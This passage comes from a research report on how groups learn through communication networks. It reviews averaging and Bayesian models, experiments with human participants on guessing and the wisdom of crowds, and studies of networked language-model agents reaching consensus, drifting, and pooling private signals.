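Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the share of Bayesian learners that would best explain the guesses, assuming everyone else averages. They estimated 10% for the villagers and 50% for the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers' share could be zero and the students' could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. About 13% of second-round guesses differed from the prediction that both models make for that round. In *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) corrected Chandrasekhar and colleagues' proposition about when a Bayesian should copy a neighbour, and confirmed that the correction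 leaves the experimental results unchanged.

Exchanging rounded guesses about a hidden graph would make some mistakes permanent. At $\gamma=0.2$, three agents who all talk to one another and have at most two outside contacts each will all misreport the same pair 0.8% of the time, which is about ten pairs out of 1,225. If they follow the majority rule, they keep these ten mistakes for ever, however large and accurate the rest of the group is. If they exchanged raw estimates, the outsiders' reports would gradually influence their estimates. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the networks of 75 Karnataka villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20–25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer.

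Banerjee and colleagues cite this study and several others to support the view that most people's rules are closer to DeGroot's than to Bayes's. A larger experiment, reported in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), complicates that view. Its 833 participants played 410 games on seven communication graphs of 18 people each. Signals were right 70% of the time, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

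In the second round, people should follow the majority of the first guesses they can see, including their own, under both models. Participants already in that majority nearly always kept their guess, but those in the minority often did too. Even when all 18 participants could see one another, only 62% of those in the minority switched, and only 31% did in one tightly connected group. They were more likely to switch when the majority against them was larger. Agranov and colleagues found that neither a larger weight on one's own guess nor a mixture of averaging and Bayesian learners reproduces the data.

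### Whom people listen to

In DeGroot's model, people gain influence by being listened to. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) tested this with four-person networks. Each participant received a noisy number and tried to estimate the average of all four numbers by exchanging estimates with neighbours. Their final estimates reflected double counting, as DeMarzo and colleagues predicted, but people who listened to many others also gained influence. Corazzini and colleagues explain this with a rule in which people pay more attention to those who have more sources.

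Other economists ran an experiment with four-person groups on three different networks and came to the opposite conclusion. People with more listeners had too much influence, and a rule that gave influence to those who listen to more people did not fit the data. Agranov and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that seems to support Corazzini's account. From the third round on, participants' brain activity reflected a greater weight on the guesses of well-connected neighbours.

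When listening is mutual, as in Costa's model, people who hear many others are also heard by many others. Both accounts then give these hubs the most influence, but in different amounts. In the star of 50 agents, the centre's influence is 0.34 with equal weights and 0.59 if agents weight each person by the number of people that person hears. In the second case, the rounded result is always the centre's own report, including all 245 of its mistakes.

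### Gains in yes-or-no tasks

Participants in the 18-person groups did better than they would have done alone. Agranov and colleagues measure success by the net share of people with wrong signals who end up with the right guess. When everyone could see everyone and at least 12 signals were right, this share reached about 0.5 by the second round and rose only a little afterwards. With 12 right signals, about 15 people guessed correctly, although counting the first guesses would have given all 18 the answer. The final majority was wrong in only one of 38 games.

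People did worse in the other communication graphs, for different reasons. In graphs made up of one or two tight groups of nine, they did as well as in the fully connected graph when most signals were right, but they often failed when the signals were nearly tied. The members of a tight group settled early on their local majority, which was sometimes wrong.

On a graph with a hub connected to everyone, Bayesian players would all know the majority of the signals by round three, because the hub sees every first guess and the others can copy the hub. The participants lost much of this information. In the star, a hub whose own signal was in the minority switched only 48% of the time after seeing the other 17 guesses. With 30% of signals wrong, this leaves the hub wrong about 18% of the time, even if the majority is always right. The outer players who disagreed with the hub then copied it only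 46% of the time. As a result, games with a hub went no better when more of the signals were right.

In one of the hub networks, Agranov and colleagues gave the hub no signal and told everyone so. This removed more than 70% of the errors that hubs had made when their own signal was in the minority, and the other players became more willing to copy the hub. A hub that collects reports may therefore be more accurate if it has no observation of its own to favour.

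*Learning in Networks* (Choi and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems in groups of 40, again with signals that were right 70% of the time. It compared three communication graphs. Groups were more likely to hold on to a wrong consensus in the "Royal Family" graph, which combines a few celebrities with local contacts, while disagreement was more likely to last in a graph divided into communities. DeGroot's rule predicts both patterns. Agranov and colleagues note that 25–30% of the participants never changed their first guess, or at least ten stubborn people per group. They are less dangerous than the single bot in Amir and colleagues' theorem, because each holds on to an independent signal that is usually right.

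In *An Experiment on Network Density*, Dasaratha and He (2019) had people guess one after another, with each person seeing only some of the earlier guesses. People were more accurate with this information than when guessing alone, but the gain was twice as large when they saw few predecessors as when they saw many. We would expect this from double counting, since a person who sees more predecessors meets the same signals more often.

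People can even gain from guesses that contain no new information. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) gave participants a public data set and let some of them see what others had done with the same data. Those participants chose the best action more often. Presumably some people read the data better than others, and the rest could copy them. Costa's model does not include this benefit, since every agent processes its observations without error.

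### Guessing numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experimental evidence against social influence. The participants were 144 students at ETH Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12 people. Each group answered six questions on geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and gave five estimates in a row for each. For two questions participants saw no one else's answers, for two they saw the average of the group's previous estimates, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

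Seeing others' answers brought the estimates much closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, where an outsider seeking advice would be less likely to look for it. Participants nevertheless became more confident.

These results say less against averaging than the title suggests, because the collective error measures the group's average estimate and not the accuracy of its members. With $x_i$ for the estimates, $\bar x$ for their mean and $\theta$ for the truth,

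$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\theta)^2=(\bar x-\theta)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individuals, the first term on the right is the collective error, and the last is the diversity of the group. If diversity falls while the collective error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150, so their mean is 110. If each moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 95, 105 and 130. The mean is still 110, but the average squared error falls from 967 to 317. Talking therefore makes the members of such a group more accurate on average than they would be alone, but it doesn't help someone who averages all their answers.

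Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. In their online experiment, they randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group without communication, and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. The group's collective estimate improved in decentralised networks, even though individual estimates became more alike, but got worse in centralised networks.

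| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | The average or all of the group's 12 estimates | The estimates of their neighbours in the network |
| Score | Squared error of the group's estimate, on a logarithmic scale | Normalised absolute error of the group's estimate |
| Effect on the group's estimate | No significant improvement | Improvement if decentralised, loss if centralised |
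| Effect on the spread of estimates | Narrower | Narrower |

The shape of the network explains the loss in centralised groups, which move towards the central person's estimate. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But centralisation cannot explain why Lorenz's groups failed to improve, because everyone in them had equal access to everyone's answers.

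Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 group results for each of their three conditions. The collective error did fall slightly when people saw others' answers, especially when they saw the average, and some of the statistical tests supported this.

The starting estimates matter too. In Lorenz's data, the typical guess was too low, but a few people guessed far too high. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, while the median first estimate was 130 and the mean was 2,644. A person at the median who moved 2% of the way to the mean would arrive at 180, almost exactly right, but one who moved halfway would arrive at 1,387. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models people as particles that attract one another, reproduces the results of an earlier experiment and concludes that the benefit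 of influence depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants in total and also found that network structure alone does not decide the outcome.

The third factor is who changes their mind. Becker and colleagues observed that accurate people revised their estimates less than inaccurate ones. Tian and colleagues trace this finding back to experiments with the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert opinions that the RAND Corporation developed in the mid-20th century. In one of those experiments, the people who kept their estimates were more accurate than both those who changed them and the group as a whole.

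When everyone has the same position in the network, a person's influence is inversely proportional to the weight they give to others. Suppose half the group has an error variance of 1 and gives others a weight of 0.2, while the other half has a variance of 4 and gives others a weight of 0.5. The accurate people then have 2.5 times as much influence as the inaccurate ones, and the variance of the group's final estimate is 33% lower than that of the plain average.

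The bag experiments exclude this benefit by design, because every signal is equally reliable. A participant who refuses to change is no more likely to be right than anyone else, so stubbornness only wastes information. Stubbornness might or might not help observers of a hidden graph. In the office data, some people appear to see their network much more accurately than others, but averaging would benefit from this only if the accurate people also know or sense that they are accurate.

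### Choosing whom to follow

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed whose estimates each participant saw. Outside the laboratory, people can stop listening to colleagues who are often wrong. Tian and colleagues mention a study in which social influence made collective estimates more accurate when participants received feedback and could change their connections.

People can quickly identify good observers if they get feedback. If two colleagues with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 each report on 20 pairs whose true state later becomes known, the better one will have made fewer mistakes about 93% of the time. But observers of a hidden graph usually get no such feedback, because nobody can check the links. They could instead judge each colleague by how often that colleague agrees with the majority. This works if mistakes are independent, but it rewards the wrong people if most of the group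 shares a mistake.

### From guesses to graphs

Participants in the bag experiments received only one signal, at the start of each game. Their results therefore apply to the one-look set-up and cannot show whether people would keep weighing new observations correctly against their neighbours' opinions. The experimenters also drew the signals independently, so participants did not have to contend with shared mistakes, as those in Lorenz's experiment did. There, the geometric mean of the first estimates, the better summary of these skewed data, was 12% to 55% below the truth on all six questions. Guesses of a number can also fall on both sides of the truth, so averaging can reduce their absolute error, which it cannot do for raw estimates of a link.

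The experiments are also small and short. Most of the studies described here used groups of four to 40 people, and in the 18-person games nearly all the learning happened in the first three rounds. The long-run limits in the theorems hardly matter at this scale. Whether people switch when the first round of evidence goes against them matters more, and about half of those in the minority did not switch.

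None of these experiments asked people to reconstruct a network together. Participants answered one question at a time, while the 50-node graph requires 1,225 answers, too many for anyone to weigh each one as carefully against the neighbours' answers. A group would probably divide the pairs among its members, much as groups divided information in some of the oldest experiments on communication networks. In the 1950s, researchers at MIT gave three to five people different pieces of a puzzle and let them pass messages only along certain channels. According to the survey by Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, star-shaped groups did best when the pieces only had to be collected in one place. Groups without a centre did better when the pieces needed further work, and the person in the middle of a star often could not keep up with the messages.

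## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

Language models are convenient for testing the averaging model because a researcher can connect copies of one in any communication graph and control exactly what each copy reads. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) points out another advantage over people: a researcher can put the same situation to a single agent hundreds of times, change one detail at a time, and estimate how likely each answer is.

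Groups of models increasingly work together in practice, so the results also matter in their own right. Most experiments use models that are small or much older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so each finding applies mainly to the models named with it.

### How fast the agents agree, and on what

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, collected 764 experiments, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each, 20 agents discussed a topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started out for, against or neutral. In most experiments, each agent was told how much weight to give its own previous opinion, usually 60% or 80%, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against)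 to 1 (for).

The agents usually came close to agreeing. In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of their scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The number of rounds the standard deviation took to halve closely matched the prediction from the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, so the communication graph affected the speed of agreement much as in DeGroot's model.

The averaging model failed to predict what the groups would agree on. Its prediction, the influence-weighted average of the starting opinions, missed the final opinions by 0.32 (root mean squared error). This is a large error, because an average of 20 opinions drawn evenly from 0, 0.5 and 1 nearly always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The groups instead followed the language model's leanings. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that started against it tended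 to stay there. Groups discussing veganism drifted the other way. These questions have no correct answer, so the study could not measure accuracy and had no single-agent baseline.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) examined the individual updates behind such shifts in eight openly available models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It measured the probability that a model gave to a claim. Fifteen claims were true, fifteen were popular falsehoods, such as the belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, and fifteen were unsettled. In most of the 73,080 exchanges, a model that had apparently stated one probability was given a peer's probability, either the same or different, and then stated a new one. The rest were controls without a peer.

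These models often moved to an estimate outside the range between their own and their peer's, which averaging never does. Sometimes they moved away from the peer, as an agent with a negative weight would. Part of the movement was not a response to the peer, since the models also changed their answers when no peer spoke. The table shows the results, where drift is the change in the average of two agents' estimates after they hear each other.

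| Model | Updates outside the range of the two estimates | Moves away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated groups' final view of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 | Reject |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believe |
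| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believe |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 | Reject |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 | Reject |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 | Reject |

For the last column, Dhayalkar fitted a function to each model's measured updates and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Real groups of 12 agents mostly gave similar results. On false claims, groups of Qwen2.5 7B ended at an average probability of 0.73, groups of Llama at 0.14, and groups of Mistral at 0.47, close to undecided. Two models drifted slightly downwards on false claims in single exchanges, but their groups came to believe the claims. This is probably because the table averages drift over all combinations of starting estimates, whereas a group moves according to the drift near its current estimates.

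Groups of the larger 7B Qwen model accepted false claims that groups of the 3B model rejected. But the 3B model was not better at telling true claims from false ones, because its beliefs generally drifted down, and its real groups also ended below 0.5 on a true claim.

Dhayalkar concludes that the communication graph hardly matters, because its connectivity explained none of the variation in the simulated groups' final averages. This test cannot distinguish language models from agents that average their neighbours' opinions. Connectivity governs how fast a group agrees, and it would also explain almost none of the variation in the final average among averaging agents with randomly assigned starting opinions.

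The effect of the starting average is a better test, because averaging preserves the starting average. Among groups of the two smallest Qwen models, starting the average at 0.3 or 0.7 made no difference. For four other models, a difference in the starting average shrank to between 17% and 49% of its original size.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared drift

The findings on speed and destination are compatible if agents average and also drift. Suppose that in each round an agent averages with its neighbours and then moves a share $\delta$ of the way towards an answer $m$ that the model favours:

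$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\delta m$$

Every agent receives the same push, so the push cancels out of the differences between agents. In the long run, these differences shrink by a factor of $(1-\delta)|\lambda_2|$ per round, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. The distance between the group's influence-weighted average and $m$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\delta$ per round.

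With $\lambda_2=0.8$, disagreement halves in 2.5 rounds when $\delta=0.05$ and in 3.1 rounds without drift. This difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. After 80 rounds with drift, however, the starting opinions account for less than 2% of the result.

When agents learn a hidden graph, this kind of drift is an error they all share, so adding agents does not reduce it. Further discussion can increase it, because the agents drift again in every round.

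Suppose each agent in a very large group looks once at the 50-node graph with an error rate of 0.2, all agents have equal influence, and their estimates drift towards "link" with $\delta=0.05$. For an unlinked pair, the average estimate starts at 0.2 and passes one half after ten rounds. The group then reports links between all 1,075 unlinked pairs, whereas a lone observer would get about 245 pairs wrong after one look. Without drift, the group would recover the whole graph. A program that averaged the agents' first reports would avoid the drift from discussion, but not any bias already in those reports.

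Drift also reduces the influence of stubborn agents. Dhayalkar's simulations included agents who always gave a probability of 0.95. If these agents made up 10% of the group and the others averaged their own probability equally with a random neighbour's, the group average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.86 in 30 rounds. In the simulations with fitted models, the stubborn agents moved the final average by at most 0.15. Their main effect was to prevent agreement.

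### How agents respond to disagreement

Models that give yes-or-no answers also depart from averaging, in a way that resembles the majority rule in the experiments with people. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them and let them reconsider. The agents kept their answers until disagreement passed a threshold, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority did.

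Agents that applied either threshold to reports of links would be less accurate than agents that took a majority vote. Suppose that an agent and its ten neighbours make independent reports, each with an error rate of 0.2. If the agent switches only when at least eight neighbours disagree with it, it gets about 79 of the 1,225 pairs wrong after one round, because it keeps many of its own mistakes. If it switches when at least four disagree, it gets about 119 wrong, because it abandons many of its own correct reports. If it takes a majority vote that includes its own report, it gets about 14 wrong.

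The number of neighbours matters as well as the fraction who disagree. Baumann and Starnini built networks of 1,000 agents, all copies of mistral:7b, which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the agent did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30% of their contacts had shared it. For agents with 152 contacts, the threshold was about 10%.

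Predictions based on the measured responses matched the spread of posts through the full networks well, but only when they included the number of contacts. Predictions based on the fraction alone were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in Barabási–Albert graphs. Sharing a post is neither correct nor incorrect, so the study had no accuracy score and no comparison with a lone agent.

The same pattern would make hubs bad at learning a hidden graph. At an error rate of 0.2, about 30 of a hub's 152 contacts would report a link that does not exist, well above the hub's threshold. An agent with 20 contacts would receive about four such reports and usually reject the link. Averaging with equal weights would treat 20% the same way for both agents. It is unknown whether models treat reports of links as they treat political posts.

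### Private signals about a number

The experiment closest to the question of this report gave each agent its own noisy signal about an unknown number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, wanted to know what happens when agents pay attention to only some of the messages they could read. They scored each source by multiplying $W_{ij}$, the share of agent $i$'s exposure that comes from source $j$, by $\pi_j$, a measure of the source's standing in the network. They then converted the scores into weights:

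$$C_{ij}=\frac{(W_{ij}\pi_j)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k (W_{ik}\pi_k)^{1/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ spreads attention more evenly across sources. If three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the highest-scoring source gets 99.8% of the weight at $\beta=0.1$, 50% at $\beta=1$ and 35% at $\beta=10$.

Liu and colleagues set the width themselves, by showing each agent only the highest-weighted messages that together made up 90% of the weight. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents hear from few sources, but not how narrowly the models would focus if they received every message.

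In this experiment, an agent with a wrong answer was at the centre of a group of 12 copies of a Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the error of the group's estimate and its spread over eight runs. In the columns marked "balanced", an extra mechanism reduced the weight of any source that received more than its share of attention.

| Model | Narrow attention ($\beta=0.1$) | Wide attention ($\beta=10$) | Narrow, balanced | Wide, balanced |
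|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 57.6 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 5.1 | 45.9 ± 22.2 | 37.2 ± 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.3 ± 3.5 | 8.0 ± 4.1 | 7.7 ± 4.6 | 9.4 ± 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.5 ± 4.7 | 5.4 ± 4.1 | 15.5 ± 23.6 | 5.4 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.5 ± 3.7 | 12.5 ± 8.9 | 15.2 ± 21.0 | 12.1 ± 16.9 |

Groups with wide attention had smaller errors at every model size, because their members could weigh the other signals against the leader's wrong answer. Larger models did not reliably do better. Balancing helped under narrow attention, but the large spreads for the 3B and 7B models indicate that it failed in some runs. Under wide attention, balancing made little difference for most models but quadrupled the smallest model's error.

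Liu and colleagues varied the set-up with the 3B model. When they stopped giving well-placed sources extra weight, the error under narrow attention fell from about 42 to 5.5. As long as there was some extra weight, its size made almost no difference, nor did the weight agents gave their own starting signals. Narrow attention also remained harmful in five variants, including some where agents joined late or played the sceptic. Its errors in these variants ranged from 18.4 to 59.1, and balancing reduced them to between 1.9 and 6.5.

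They also calculated how many independent observers a group of 12 is worth.

| Communication graph | Narrow attention | Wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Small world | 4.3 | 11.2 |
| Communities | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| All agents with equally many neighbours | 12.0 | 12.0 |

These numbers come from the weights, not from the models' answers, so they show what groups would achieve if the agents followed the weights. Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow enough, a group with a dominant source is worth at most eight observers, however large the group is. A dominant source is the kind of prominent group that prevents wisdom in Golub and Jackson's theorem. With perfect balancing, the group would be worth as many observers as it has members, as it is with Metropolis weights.

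The agents followed the weights to a fair degree. The influence-weighted average of the starting signals explained 74% of the variation in the groups' estimates, compared with 28% for a plain average. The averaging model did much better here than it did for Gemini's opinions on Bitcoin, probably because language models have no leanings about an arbitrary number but strong ones about topics in their training data. If so, averaging would work better for anonymous nodes in a hidden graph than for, say, well-known proteins.

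Liu and colleagues did not report the error of an agent that relied only on its own signal. The number test therefore shows that reading many colleagues is better than reading one misinformed leader, but it does not show that either is better than working alone.

### Groups whose members know different things

Liu and colleagues did measure how lone agents performed in two other tasks, in which no agent had enough information to answer alone. In HiddenBench, each agent holds different clues to a multiple-choice problem. In Werewolf, villagers combine their alibis to identify a hidden liar. In both, a misinformed or lying agent was at the centre of the network, and groups outperformed lone agents when attention was wide.

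With a misinformed leader, groups of eight copies of Qwen2.5 7B solved 8% of the HiddenBench problems under narrow attention and 73% under wide attention. Without the misinformed leader, they solved 58% and 72%, respectively. In Werewolf, groups of six never found the liar under narrow attention but did so in 87% of games under wide attention. Groups of 16 found the liar in 59% of games under wide attention.

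Reading more messages did not help every model. A lone Llama 3.1 8B agent solved about 8% of the HiddenBench problems, and groups of these agents solved 27% with wide attention despite the misinformed leader. Without the leader, the groups solved 55% with narrow attention but only 33% with wide attention, probably because the weaker model could not make good use of so many messages.

The advantage of wide attention nearly disappeared in a debate task where every agent had the whole question. Accuracy rose only from 30% to 37% as attention widened, and removing the misinformed leader had no consistent effect. Copies of one model that see the same question probably make many of the same mistakes, so they have little to learn from one another.

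Which agents are at the centre of the network can also matter. When agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours', placing two stronger models at the hubs instead of the edge reduced the number of conflicts by 1.5 in groups of eight and by 10.6 in groups of 50. In a coding task with separately scored parts, central placement helped in some repetitions and hurt in others. In a simulated fishery, every group got a perfect score. None of these three tests measures whether pooling observations corrects mistaken ones.

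In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) gave 100 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different documents and asked them questions with one correct answer, one wrong answer and a "don't know" option. About 35% of the agents received a document with the right answer, and the others received documents at random, some of them misleading or empty. The agents then exchanged answers for ten rounds.

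| Questions about | Correct agents, answers only | Correct agents, messages of up to 50 tokens | Correct agents, messages of up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News events | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| Novels | 54% | 63% | 70% |
| Facts that changed after training | 46% | 51% | 54% |

Longer messages helped, but each increase in length helped less. When agents exchanged only answers, the results for questions about news events and novels varied widely, which suggests that whole groups often moved to the same answer. When agents also gave reasons, the results for these questions varied much less.

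Jain and colleagues did not test the same agents alone, so their results don't show whether working in groups made the agents more accurate. If the 35% with the right document answered correctly and everyone else chose at random between the two definite answers, 67.5% would be right. Only the groups with the longest messages about novels did better than that. But misleading documents probably make a lone agent less accurate than chance, so the agents may still have done better in groups than they would have alone.

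Groups of 500 agents were not consistently better than groups of 100, and for facts that had changed after training, larger groups had a smaller share of correct agents. A shared error would produce this result, since all the agents remembered the same outdated facts. More agents ended up correct when well-connected agents had the right documents or ran on a stronger model.

### Looking in different places

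A group can also lose its advantage before any averaging takes place if its members make the same observations. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells for high payoffs over 15 rounds. Each agent saw the complete records of three neighbours. The payoffs contained no errors to correct, so agents could gain from one another only by sharing the search.

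Agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so 16 agents learned the value of one cell instead of 16. Adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, while the choice among eight communication graphs changed it by less than 3 points. Shorter paths between agents led to higher payoffs when the starting points were random, but had no clear effect when the agents started together.

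He and colleagues also tested agents that used standard statistical search methods instead of a language model and saw the same neighbours' records. These agents reached average payoffs of 97 to 100 in the final round, compared with 93 to 97 for language models with random starts and 84 to 91 for those without. Choosing cells at random gave 39 to 47. The study had no agent that searched alone and learned from its own results, so it does not show how much seeing neighbours' records helped.

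The language models copied their neighbours' locations more often than people did in an earlier version of the experiment, but less selectively. Among the default agents, how often an agent copied was only weakly correlated with how much it earned (0.25). The correlation was 0.69 for people and about 0.9 for the statistical methods.

Identical agents could waste effort on a hidden graph by checking the same pairs of nodes. Sixteen agents that each have time to check 77 pairs can together cover all 1,225, but if they all choose the same 77, averaging gives them no information about the other 1,148.
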